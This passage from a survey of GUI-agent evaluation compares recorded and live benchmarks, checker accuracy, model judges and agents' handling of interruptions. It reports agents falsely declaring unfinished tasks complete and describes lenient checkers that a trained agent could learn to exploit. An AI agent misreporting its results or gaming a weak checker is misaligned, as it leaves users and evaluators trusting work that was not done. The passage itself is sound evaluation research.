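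OpenCUA-7B scored higher than OpenAI's agent on the recorded AgentNetBench but 1.7 points lower in live tests at 15 steps. That live gap is too small to mean much, because OpenCUA-7B's three live runs ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute their model's higher recorded score to training on the same kinds of tasks and actions as AgentNetBench. OpenAI's agent correctly recognised when a task was finished 80.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. The live lead of OpenAI's agent grew to 3.2 points at 50 steps and 4.8 at 100, which fits the argument that recorded scores become less informative as live agents get more steps to correct themselves.

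The operating system of the training data also matters. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on Ubuntu demonstrations did better on OSWorld, while models trained on Windows and macOS demonstrations did better on AgentNetBench. A developer who chose training data by AgentNetBench score could therefore end up with the worse model for Ubuntu.

Finally, a live score depends on the whole set-up as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues added a component that summarises each step, Qwen3-VL-4B's AndroidWorld score rose from 27.0% to 36.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.4% to 39.1%. In Qu and colleagues' data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.6%, 17 points more than Yang and colleagues measured without summaries. Yang and colleagues allowed 20 steps per task and required the agent to declare the task finished, and either rule could lower a score. These differences are as large as the gap between GPT-4o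 and GUI-Libra-3B, so pairing a recorded score with a live score from another set-up can create or hide a reversal.

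## How a live test is run and judged

A live run produces a changed device and a record of what the agent did, and a checker then has to decide whether the agent completed the task. The live score therefore depends on the checker's decision, though comparisons between recorded and live scores usually treat the live score as correct. AndroidWorld is an example of how this checking is done.

### One AndroidWorld task from start to finish

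Rawles and colleagues print the code for one of AndroidWorld's simplest tasks, sending a text message. A run has five stages:

1. The program picks a random phone number and a random message and inserts them into a template for the instruction. A seed, which fixes the random choices, lets other evaluators generate the same task.
2. It empties the phone's database of text messages, so that an old message can't satisfy the check.
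3. The agent receives the instruction and the current screen, and acts until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The limit is about twice the number of steps a person needs, such as 10 for taking a photo and 40 for entering several expenses.
4. The checker opens the message database and looks for a message with the right number and text.
5. The program empties the database again, ready for the next task.

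The checker ignores the agent's taps, so the agent can open the wrong conversation, go back and still pass. But the printed check also ignores the agent's other actions, so an agent that sent the message to a wrong number and then to the right one would pass too.

### What AndroidWorld covers

The calendar, settings, note-taking and recipe apps account for about half of AndroidWorld's 116 task templates, while the drawing app has only one. Random details can change a task's difficulty as well as its wording. Entering an expense under "Housing" is easier than under "Food", because the Food button appears only after a sideways scroll, which Rawles and colleagues' agent consistently failed to find.

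Most tasks require the agent to change something on the phone, but some require it to answer a question, such as how many activities of a certain type the user recorded this week. The program creates the relevant records and calculates the right answer from them. In this example, the instruction specifies a single integer and the check converts the agent's reply to a number, so "3" passes and "three activities" fails.

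A few tasks combine two goals, each worth half a point. An agent that turns on Wi-Fi but doesn't open the requested app gets 0.5.

Six volunteers with programming experience tested the tasks during development and found more than 30 bugs, which the developers fixed. Two software engineers then set the human score of 80%, with one attempt per task. Most of their failures came from misreading the instruction or from small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension, so 80% is not an upper limit on what an agent can achieve.

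### Scores in late 2026

The best agents now score above that human figure. *Coati* (2026), a paper on a phone agent of the same name, reports an average of 86.5% over three trials, ranging from 82.8% to 89.7%. The agent completed 95 of the 116 tasks in all three trials. H Company, which develops models for operating computers, reported 85.1% for Holo4-27B in September 2026. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from failures, measured several other agents.

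| Agent | AndroidWorld score | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Coati | 86.5% | *Coati* |
| Holo4-27B | 85.1% | H Company |
| MobileRun with Gemini 3 Flash | 81.9% | *AndroidFlux* |
| Artemis | 77.6% | *Coati* |
| FinalRun | 71.6% | *AndroidFlux* |
| FinalRun | 59.9% | *Coati* |

The top two scores come from the agents' own developers. Higher scores exist but are hard to reproduce. *AndroidFlux* lists a published score of 97.4% for FinalRun, which is 26 points above *AndroidFlux*'s own measurement and 37 above the one in *Coati*. The three tests may have used different underlying models or settings. *Coati* does not rank its agent against published scores because a newer model can raise a score without any improvement in the agent built around it.

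### Three kinds of checker

Evaluators can't rely on an agent's own report that it has finished, because agents sometimes declare success on tasks they haven't completed. In *Coati*'s tests, the rate of these false completions was 5.4% for Coati, 7.5% for an agent called Midscene and 14.5% for FinalRun. Live tests therefore mostly use one of three kinds of checker.

| Checker | Evidence | Use on closed commercial apps |
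|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the device's state | Files, databases and settings | Rarely possible |
| Comparison with annotated essential states | Screen contents recorded during the run | Possible if the app provides a UI hierarchy |
| A model that judges the run | Screenshots and actions, sometimes the device itself | Possible |

AndroidWorld mostly judges success with code that reads the device's state. The code uses Android Debug Bridge to access the emulator's files, settings and app databases. Many Android apps store their data in the same type of database, so the same code can check different apps for a new or deleted row. Where the stored state is impractical to inspect, the code reads the screen. For example, to check that the agent set a timer without starting it, the code looks for the right time in the UI hierarchy.

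This method works because AndroidWorld's apps store their data on the device. The hotel reservation is stored on the travel company's server, so evaluators testing agents on commercial apps usually have to judge the run from what appeared on the screen.

### Matching essential states

Zhang and colleagues designed LlamaTouch to test agents on tasks in apps such as Expedia, Instagram and Discord. A person first demonstrates each task, and an annotator then marks the screen contents that any successful run should produce. For the task of emptying a shopping cart at the retailer Best Buy, the annotator marked the text "Your cart is empty" and another piece of text that identifies the cart page. The agent can reach that page by any route.

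To judge a run, the checker goes through its screens and looks for each essential state in order. It starts by finding a screen that corresponds to the annotated one. Every Android screen belongs to an activity, a named part of an app, and the names must match. Some apps use one activity for several different pages, so annotators can also require the contents to be similar. The checker converts the text of each screen into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

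cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The screens match if the result is above 0.85, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This lets the checker recognise a shopping page even if its recommended products have changed.

The checker then examines the marked elements. An exact match requires the same type of element with the same text and status, such as whether a box is ticked. A fuzzy match compares the meaning of the text, so a search for "Excel" can count as a search for "Microsoft Excel". Annotators can also require an element to be absent, an app to be installed or the agent to take a particular action.

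In 441 of the 496 tasks, all the essential states are on a single screen, so most tasks are judged only on the result. But 93 tasks require a particular tap, which can bring back the problem of judging agents against a fixed path. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting YouTube through the Google Play store. An annotator might mark that tapping "Uninstall" is essential, but if YouTube isn't on the phone, the task is already complete and there is no "Uninstall" button.

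The checker relies mainly on its exact conditions to reject failed runs. When Zhang and colleagues removed all of these conditions, the checker passed 86.8% of the runs, although people judged only 6.1% to be successful. Restoring the activity names reduced the pass rate to 23.2%, and restoring only the exact element matches reduced it to 15.9%. The complete checker passed 8.7%.

### How often a LlamaTouch pass is real

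The 79% of successful runs that LlamaTouch recognised is its recall, the share of real successes that it passes. This doesn't show how many of its passes were real, a figure known as precision. With TP for true positives, FN for false negatives and FP for false positives:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Zhang and colleagues don't report the checker's precision, but their other figures are enough to calculate it. For AutoDroid, people counted 69 successes, or 14.02% of the runs, so there were 492 runs. The checker passed 14.84% of them, or 73. Those passes included 73.91% of the 69 real successes, or 51, so the other 22 were false positives and precision was 51/73, or about 70%. The checker also missed 18 successes, which brings its errors to 40 and its accuracy to 452/492, or 91.87%, matching the paper. The same calculation works for the other three agents.

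| Agent | Runs | Really completed | Passed by the checker | Passed and really completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid | 492 | 69 | 73 | 51 |
| AppAgent | 495 | 33 | 54 | 31 |
| CoCo-Agent | 492 | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| Auto-UI | 495 | 9 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 1,974 | 121 | 171 | 96 |

LlamaTouch passed 96 of the 121 runs that human judges counted as successes, a recall of 79%. It also passed 75 runs that the judges counted as failures, so its precision was only 56% (96/171).

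Precision is low mainly because these agents rarely succeeded. The checker wrongly passed 75 of the 1,853 failed runs, or about 4%, but there were 15 times as many failures as successes. If p is an agent's true success rate and the checker's error rates stay the same, its reported rate is

0.79p + 0.04(1 − p)

An agent that actually completes 6% of its tasks would score about 9%, and one that completes 60% would score about 49%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of about 16%, so LlamaTouch would overstate the success of agents below that rate and understate the success of those above it. Its precision for the agent that completes 60% would be about 97%. In practice, the error rates may change too, because a strong agent's failed runs often come closer to success and may be harder to tell apart from completed ones.

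The checker ranked the four agents in the same order as the human judges, but with a smaller gap between the best two. By the human judges' count, AutoDroid completed more than twice as many tasks as AppAgent. By the checker's count, it completed only about 1.4 times as many.

### Successful runs that OSWorld-Verified rejects

Code that reads the device's state avoids many of these errors, but someone still has to decide which final states count as success. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked these decisions for 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks, and the benchmark's scripts passed about 202 of the runs (55.9%).

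The reviewers found no failures among the runs the scripts had passed. Two annotators then independently examined the runs the scripts had failed, and judged 37 and 35 of them to be successes. They agreed on 34, and Cui and colleagues counted only those as successes. The true success rate was therefore about 236/361, or 65.4%, nearly ten points above the reported score. The scripts rejected 14% of the successful runs, and about one in five of their failure verdicts was wrong.

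Cui and colleagues trace the errors to three main causes:

- Some scripts accept only one way of reaching the result. In one task, the agent had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It did so with typed commands instead of the browser's menus, and the script failed it.
- Some scripts have an incomplete list of acceptable answers. An agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed and called it "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others, but not that combination.
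- Some instructions are ambiguous. An agent asked to add a column to a table in columns A and B put it in column D, while the script looked only in column C.

The last example is debatable, since many people would expect the new column to be next to the old ones. The annotators also knew that the scripts had failed every run they were reviewing for false negatives, which may have influenced them. The review found no false positives, but even if it was perfect, about 200 passes without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. People reviewing screenshots can also miss a fault inside a file, and Cui and colleagues note that the screen often doesn't show the decisive evidence.

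*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit, found a similar problem in a review of 150 public runs that five live benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Failures reviewed | Really successful | Broken task |
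|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | State of the computer and its apps | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Altogether, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was impossible. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. OSWorld's share of false negatives, 14%, is lower than the one in five that Cui and colleagues found, but with 57 runs the true share could be from about 7% to 25%.

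WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in this sample. Its checker looks up records in the software's database, much as AndroidWorld looks up a text message. WebArena, which often compares the text of an answer, did worse, failing an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but the difference fits Rawles and colleagues' argument that checks based on stored data are more durable than checks based on what the screen shows.

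### Checks that accept too much

Dong and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, so their audit can't reveal false positives. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checkers automatically, looked for both kinds of error in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks. One model read each checker's code and tried to construct wrong results that the checker would accept or right results that it would reject. A second model tried to refute each suspected defect.

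Of the 82 checkers, 27 had at least one such error, and these errors made the checkers too lenient more often than too strict. In a task that required assigning transactions to customers, the checker compared only five totals, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

These results are consistent with the absence of false positives in OSWorld-Verified, because Cui and colleagues reviewed what ordinary agents had done, while *Veritas* searched for anything that could fool the checker. A flaw in the checker that agents rarely trigger by accident may not affect today's scores, but it matters more if developers train an agent on the checker's verdicts, because training rewards any behavior that passes the check.

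AndroidWorld's published summaries suggest some gaps of this kind. Before asking an agent to delete a particular file, the program adds other files that the agent should leave alone. As summarized, the check tests only whether the named file is gone, so an agent that emptied the whole folder would pass. The full code may be stricter.

### Models as judges

A model can judge a run without task-specific code. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in their live tests on Chinese commercial apps. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it is given. Cui and colleagues compared several judge designs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on runs by an agent based on the same model.

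The table shows the precision, recall and F1 of the verdicts. F1 combines precision and recall as it did for typed text, but here they are calculated from verdicts rather than overlapping words. The OSWorld-Verified figures compare the verdicts with the human labels, while the AndroidWorld figures apparently compare them with the benchmark's own verdicts. The last row is calculated from the audit.

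| Judge | Evidence | OSWorld-Verified precision | OSWorld-Verified recall | OSWorld-Verified F1 | AndroidWorld F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 85.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| WebRL | Final screenshot and all actions | 91.6% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| ZeroGUI | Screenshots only (last 15 on OSWorld-Verified) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| ProRe | Record of the run and new checks on the device | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
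| VAGEN | Selected screenshots and, if needed, the device | 94.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Benchmark's scripts | Final state of the computer | 100% | 85.6% | 92.2% | |

A judge that sees only the final screenshot misses more than a quarter of the successful runs, often because the last screen doesn't show what the agent changed earlier. VAGEN, a judge designed by Cui and colleagues, starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to judge the run, it looks at earlier screenshots, and then it can operate the device itself. After an agent buys a book, for example, VAGEN can open the shop's order page to check for the order. The same approach could verify a hotel booking on a commercial app without access to the company's server. But a judge that can operate the device can also change the evidence or cancel the booking.

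VAGEN was slightly more accurate than OSWorld-Verified's scripts, at 92.9% compared with 90.6%. The scripts never passed a failed run but rejected 34 successful ones, while VAGEN wrongly passed about 14 runs and wrongly rejected about 11. Because VAGEN's errors nearly cancel out, it gives a better estimate of the agent's success rate. The scripts are the better choice when every passed run must be a true success.

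The judge and the agent were both Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may have shared some misunderstandings. This probably had little effect. When Cui and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge instead, VAGEN's F1 against the scripts' verdicts fell only from 86.2% to 85.3%.

The results for a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, are harder to interpret because the human labels seem to have changed between comparisons. VAGEN's F1 was 89.3% and DigiRL's only 59.7%, so judges had more trouble when successes were rare. VAGEN's published precision and recall imply that people marked 111 runs as successful, while DigiRL's imply 102. The runs were apparently the same, so this count should be the same for every judge.

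Human labels are uncertain even when they are consistent. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web runs that other annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight of them. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one that showed a phone screen.

Dong and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two judges agree on a share A of the runs and would agree on a share E by chance, then

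κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they both reviewed, but κ was only 0.59 because they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. People and models agreed less often, on 76–82% of these runs, with κ between 0.19 and 0.32. These runs were harder than average because they included every case on which the two models had disagreed. On all 150 runs, the models agreed with each other 92.7% of the time, with a κ of 0.71. Two models can therefore agree with each other much more than either agrees with people, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

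The choice of judge also affects how unreliable a benchmark appears. On the same 104 runs, one model judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts to be wrong, while one group of people put the figure at 20.2%. The two models found 14 and 10 false negatives with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. An evaluator who saves only a text log of each run may therefore be unable to find the checker's mistakes later.

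A live test lets the agent take any path to complete a task, but the checker may misjudge the result. False negatives, where the checker rejects a successful run, lower scores by more points as agents improve. If OSWorld-Verified's scripts continued to reject 14% of successful runs, an agent that completed every task would score about 86%. Agents that completed 90% and 95% of the tasks would score about 77% and 81%.

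## Events on a live device that recordings leave out

Even with a perfect checker, a live test only measures how an agent handles the conditions it meets during the run. On an ordinary phone, these conditions include adverts, slow pages and app crashes, which people tend to leave out when they record demonstrations. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a live test covering 80 Chinese phone apps, also has a recorded reference path for each task. Its annotators removed loading screens, adverts and permission requests from these paths.

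Many live tests omit these conditions too, especially those that run open-source apps on an emulator. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise AndroidWorld in *D-GARA* for having no pop-ups, crashes or similar disruptions, which they call anomalies.

| Condition | What a stored screen can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions, such as pop-ups, adverts, permission requests and crashes | The interruption itself | What follows if the agent handles it badly |
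| Timing | A page that is still loading | Whether the page has changed by the time the agent acts |
| Content that differs by account or day | One account on one day | The same task for another user or on a later date |
| Screen size, language and system version | The device used for the recording | The same task on another device |
| The agent's own mistakes | Mistakes that somebody chose to record | The results of all other mistakes |

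Differences in content and devices are the easiest to add to a recorded dataset because someone can record the same task again with another account or phone. The other conditions are harder to add because their effects depend on what the agent does and how quickly.

### Recorded interruptions

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song et al., 2025) contains 5,318 tasks collected by recording volunteers on websites and Windows applications. In 200 of the tasks, the volunteer ran into one of seven problems: a click that had no effect, a login page, a captcha, an advert, a cookie notice, a slow page or a lost connection. The agent has two extra actions for these cases, waiting and asking a person for help.

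UI-TARS-1.5-7B matched every step in 21.6% of 302 ordinary tasks, but in only 4.7% of 197 tasks with a problem. CogAgent-9B fell from 14.4% to 2.1%. The two sets contain different tasks, so the problems may not account for the whole drop. UI-TARS located its targets about as well in both sets (62.3% and 61.8%), but it chose the right action at 28.9% of steps in the tasks with a problem, compared with 35.4% in the ordinary ones. For example, when a login page appeared on the classifieds site 58.com, it proposed clicking "58.com". Yang and colleagues expect this to cause an endless loop of redirects on the live site, but in the recorded test it counts as only one wrong step.

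AITZ-Noise shows that a recorded interruption has little effect on the rest of a task. Xu and colleagues made it by inserting one advert at a random point in each of the 2,504 demonstrations in AITZ, which come from Android in the Wild. Qwen2-VL-7B responded correctly to only 17.4% of the adverts, but its step accuracy over the whole dataset fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 43.9%. OS-Atlas-7B responded correctly to 21.7% of the adverts, and its step accuracy fell from 48.6% to 45.1%.

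The agents' failures on adverts are enough to explain both falls. If the demonstrations average 6.5 ordinary steps, as in Android in the Wild, adding one advert to each would lower step accuracy by about 3.9 points for Qwen2-VL and 3.6 for OS-Atlas, even if nothing else changed. On a phone, an agent that can't close an advert may never reach the next page.

A recording can include some of the consequences of tapping an advert. Xu and colleagues also recorded 100 tasks in 20 apps with many adverts, and sometimes tapped an advert on purpose to store the pages it led to. UI-TARS-1.5-7B matched every step in 15.0% of these tasks, compared with about 39% of the ordinary ones. But the tasks with adverts were also longer, averaging 12.7 steps compared with 5.6 or 8.2 for the ordinary ones. Extrapolating the ordinary tasks' results to 12.7 steps with the pᵀ formula gives a success rate of 12–23%,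 so the adverts may have added little to the difficulty.

### Interruptions during live runs

D-GARA interrupts agents while they work on an Android emulator. It has 152 tasks in eight commercial apps, including Weibo, Amazon and the Chinese map service Amap. Before each action, the software searches the UI hierarchy for chosen words. For example, if an Amap screen contains at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", a request for location permission appears. If the agent accepts, it is sent to a settings page, where it must turn the permission on and then return to its task. If the agent refuses, Amap closes. A recorded dataset would normally contain only one of these outcomes.

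The table shows how many of the 152 tasks each agent completed with and without interruptions. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show how many tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse.

| Agent | No interruption | Interrupted | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 (80.3%) | 104 (68.4%) | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 (69.1%) | 92 (60.5%) | 35 | 22 |
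| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 (69.1%) | 70 (46.1%) | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 (50.7%) | 60 (39.5%) | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 (59.9%) | 41 (27.0%) | 55 | 5 |

The average fall is 17.5 points. Chen and colleagues also report the share of previously completed tasks that each agent still completed when interrupted, which was 66.7% for GPT-4o. This figure exaggerates the harm from interruptions. An interruption can hardly help an agent, so the 22 tasks that GPT-4o completed only when interrupted probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, and the same variation must account for some of the 35 it lost. The net fall of 13 tasks is a better estimate.

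The harm depends heavily on whether the agent can close the dialog. In a further comparison, some dialogs had a "Close" button, while others offered only a longer route, such as "Install Now". Of the tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could do undisturbed, it completed 96.2% when it could close the dialog and 41.3% when it had to deal with the request and find its way back. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the figures were 82.4% and 9.3%. Judging by the percentages, the two conditions covered different tasks, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

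An interruption can also lead to a mistake after the agent seems to have dealt with it. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its history showed the term as already entered, and it didn't notice that the search bar now held a suggested term instead. In a recorded test, the history normally matches the next stored screen, so this mistake wouldn't arise.

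MobileBench-OL tests agents on physical phones with real accounts. Its noise test repeats 310 ordinary tasks with a 20% chance of a disturbance at each step. The phone may carry out an action twice or not at all, or the agent may see a loading page or a pop-up. The table gives success rates for six of the 12 agents.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Action repeated | Action skipped | Loading page | Pop-up |
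|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 46.1% | 37.7% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 46.5% | 37.4% | 49.4% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 15.6% |
| M3A | 40.7% | 16.5% | 22.8% | 16.7% | 22.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| T3A | 21.6% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 5.2% |

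Pop-ups account for nearly all of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's drop, and it coped well with the other disturbances. M3A and T3A, two agents from the AndroidWorld paper, did much worse with every kind of disturbance. Each of the last four columns covers fewer than 80 tasks, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. The overall effect is also somewhat diluted because about a quarter of six-step runs would contain no disturbance.

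MobileBench-OL is a live test, but its loading pages and pop-ups are stored screens. While the agent sees a stored screen, the phone carries out the agent's last action in the background. If the agent taps a loading page instead of waiting, the tap lands on the hidden real page and can take the agent somewhere unexpected. A pop-up stays until the agent taps the right button, and any other tap does nothing, whereas tapping an advert on an ordinary phone might open a shop.

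D-GARA's interruptions can send the agent to another page or close the app, while MobileBench-OL's pop-ups only block its progress. D-GARA also interrupts every task. These differences may help explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 23 points in D-GARA but less than one in MobileBench-OL.

### Changes between screenshots

Most GUI agents see one screenshot after each action, and the screen may change while they choose the next one. Xu and colleagues describe adverts that disappear after a countdown, so a slow agent's tap on the close button hits whatever was underneath. Some video adverts can't be closed at first, so a fast agent may tap too early. A sequence of stored screens can't reproduce either case, because the result depends on the agent's speed.

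*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that require watching a changing screen, such as handling messages as they arrive or recording audio for a length of time shown on a live display. It uses an emulator and 27 open-source apps, so evaluators can add dynamic conditions to tests that use such apps. None of the nine agents completed more than one of the ten tasks of this kind, and an agent that used Gemini 3 Pro for planning completed none. Gong and colleagues also adapted 16 tasks from AndroidWorld and added calls, crashes, failed operations or pop-ups. The same agent completed 12 of them.

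DynamicGUIBench concentrates on changes that an agent can miss entirely. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built it on top of OSWorld, with 149 desktop tasks of four kinds:

- A warning or error interrupts the work.
- The task refers to something recent, such as the last setting used.
- The agent has to choose from a list that changes, such as an inbox.
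- The right action depends on something in a text, image or video that may appear only briefly.

In one task, a message telling the user to click "Refresh" appeared and vanished between two screenshots. An ordinary agent missed it and kept clicking "Login".

With a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 15.1% of these tasks, compared with 25.8% of OSWorld's. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 8.1% of these tasks and 27.2% of OSWorld's. The tasks differ, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the hidden changes.

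An experiment with an agent called DynamicUI comes closer. It records the screen as video and selects informative frames for the model. Adding those frames raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks. Adding a component that reviews the run and another that corrects the record of earlier actions raised the score to 22.1%, but the reviewer was a different model, GPT-5.4-mini. When Qwen3-VL-8B was also used as the reviewer, the complete system scored only 11.3%, below the 15.1% the model scored on its own. Missed changes may therefore explain only a small part of the low scores, although the software may also have selected the wrong frames.

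### What counts as dynamic

Researchers disagree over whether the earlier tests with pop-ups and crashes are dynamic. Chen and colleagues call a test dynamic if it runs in a working environment that responds to the agent, so they count OSWorld, AndroidWorld and D-GARA, but not GUI-Robust. Liu and colleagues count none of the four. They argue that GUI-Robust and D-GARA add only visible problems, and that the screenshot after each action still shows everything the agent needs to continue.

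The app crash in D-GARA partly supports Liu and colleagues. The search bar visibly held the wrong term, and GPT-4o erred by relying on its history instead of the screen. But they go too far in describing the state in these tests as fully observable. For example, an agent may not be able to see whether an app saved what the user typed before a crash until it looks for it.

D-GARA tests whether an agent can deal with the consequences of its choices, while DynamicGUIBench mainly tests whether it notices and remembers brief events. A recorded dataset could include many of those events if it stored video instead of single screenshots, but it couldn't include the consequences of every choice an agent might make.

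### Other accounts, days and devices

Content that differs by account or day can change the correct action. In one MobileBench-OL task, the agent has to sign in for the day, but if the account has already signed in, the page shows "Signed in today" instead of the button. The checker accepts either outcome, but a recorded dataset would need a demonstration of each. DynamicGUIBench covers part of this problem with changing lists, from which the agent has to pick an item by its price or date instead of its position. Neither test measures how much an agent's success varies between accounts or days.

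VenusBench-Mobile measures the effect of some device differences. Gong and colleagues ran each of 20 tasks in its original form, with Chinese instructions, with reworded English instructions, with a dark theme, and on a tablet in landscape mode. The average in the table is calculated from the nine agents' scores.

| Setting | Average of nine agents | Agent with Gemini 3 Pro | Agent with GPT-5.1 |
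|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.4% | 35% | 40% |
| Chinese instructions | 18.9% | 35% | 15% |
| Reworded instructions | 20.0% | 25% | 35% |
| Dark theme | 19.4% | 35% | 30% |
| Tablet | 11.1% | 30% | 20% |
| Passed in all five settings | 2.8% | 15% | 5% |

Gong and colleagues conclude from the last row that current agents are highly brittle. The averages support this only for the tablet, where success fell by more than 40%. The other changes hardly affected the average, although the GPT-5.1 agent went from eight completed tasks to three with Chinese instructions. Passing all five settings is also a demanding standard for agents that already fail most tasks, and an agent could miss it through ordinary variation between runs. Running the original version five times would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the changes.

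An evaluator could test several of these differences without a live device. Translated or reworded instructions work with the same stored screens, and a dark theme or a tablet needs only a new recording. The new recording would show whether the agent can navigate a different layout, but not whether it can recover from a wrong tap.

### Recovering from mistakes

To recover, an agent has to detect that something went wrong, determine where it is and get back to a useful screen. A success rate measures this ability only indirectly, because it doesn't separate agents that recovered from agents that never went wrong. Checking for essential states along the way, as LlamaTouch does, doesn't help much either, because an agent can wander or repeat itself between two of these states and still pass both checks.

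*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) introduces GraceBench to measure what happens between milestones. The researchers had an agent explore ten apps and build a graph of 2,909 screens, which people then reviewed. For each of 169 tasks, they marked the part of the graph that leads towards the goal, including alternative routes. Agents then did the tasks on physical phones while the researchers recorded video, which captures loading pages and pop-ups that appear between screenshots. Models used the video to label each step as on the path, going nowhere, leaving the path or returning to it, and people checked a sample of the labels.

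The deviation rate is the share of steps labelled as leaving the path. For runs that contain a loop, the loop burden is the share of steps the agent spends in loops. Two further measures describe recovery. If an agent leaves the path D times,

Recovery success = (number of times it returns) / D

Recovery ability = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_D) / D

where c is 1/L if the agent returns after L steps and 0 if it never returns. Suppose an agent looking for a hotel takes three wrong turns. It returns from one after a single step, from another after two steps, and never from the last. Its recovery success is 2/3, and its recovery ability is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

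Eleven models each did every task twice, once with a short instruction and once with step-by-step directions, for a total of 3,718 runs. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.2%) contained a deviation or a loop. Both were much more common in failed runs. With short instructions, 36.2% of the steps in failed runs were deviations, compared with 14.1% in successful runs, and 65.2% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 27.5% of successful runs.

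The table shows five of the models with short instructions.

| Model | Task success | Deviation rate | Recovery success | Recovery ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 70.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 85.8% | 0.72 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 38.1% | 83.0% | 0.64 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80.0% | 0.60 |

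GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks but had the lowest recovery ability of all 11 models. It isn't necessarily worse at recovering from a given mistake, because a strong model avoids many simple errors and the ones it does make may be harder to undo. UI-TARS-1.5-7B makes mistakes far more often, but if many of them are trivial, it can recover from most and still fail the task.

Some deviations may not be mistakes. A step counts as a deviation if it leaves the marked part of the graph, so a step on a valid route that the researchers missed also counts as a deviation. Graph datasets have the same problem, but in GraceBench the agent can continue on the unrecorded route and still complete the task.

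A fairer comparison would give every agent the same mistakes to recover from. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a test of this kind, GUI-RobustEval, with 1,216 live cases covering 11 types of error. The test is based on mistakes that 12 agents made in OSWorld, and it measures how often an agent completes the task after the error.

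## What live tests cost and how repeatable they are

A live test takes more work than a replay of stored screens. Someone has to write a check for every task, keep devices and accounts working, and undo the changes each run makes. Scores also vary between runs, partly because no reset restores everything.

### Building the tasks

Checks that read a device's stored data can require a lot of code. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines in 92 files for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 lines per task. Programmers also need to know how each app stores its data to write these checks. Because tasks share code, the average probably overstates how much code is needed to add a task to an app that AndroidWorld already covers, but it leaves out the time people spend studying the apps and fixing bugs.

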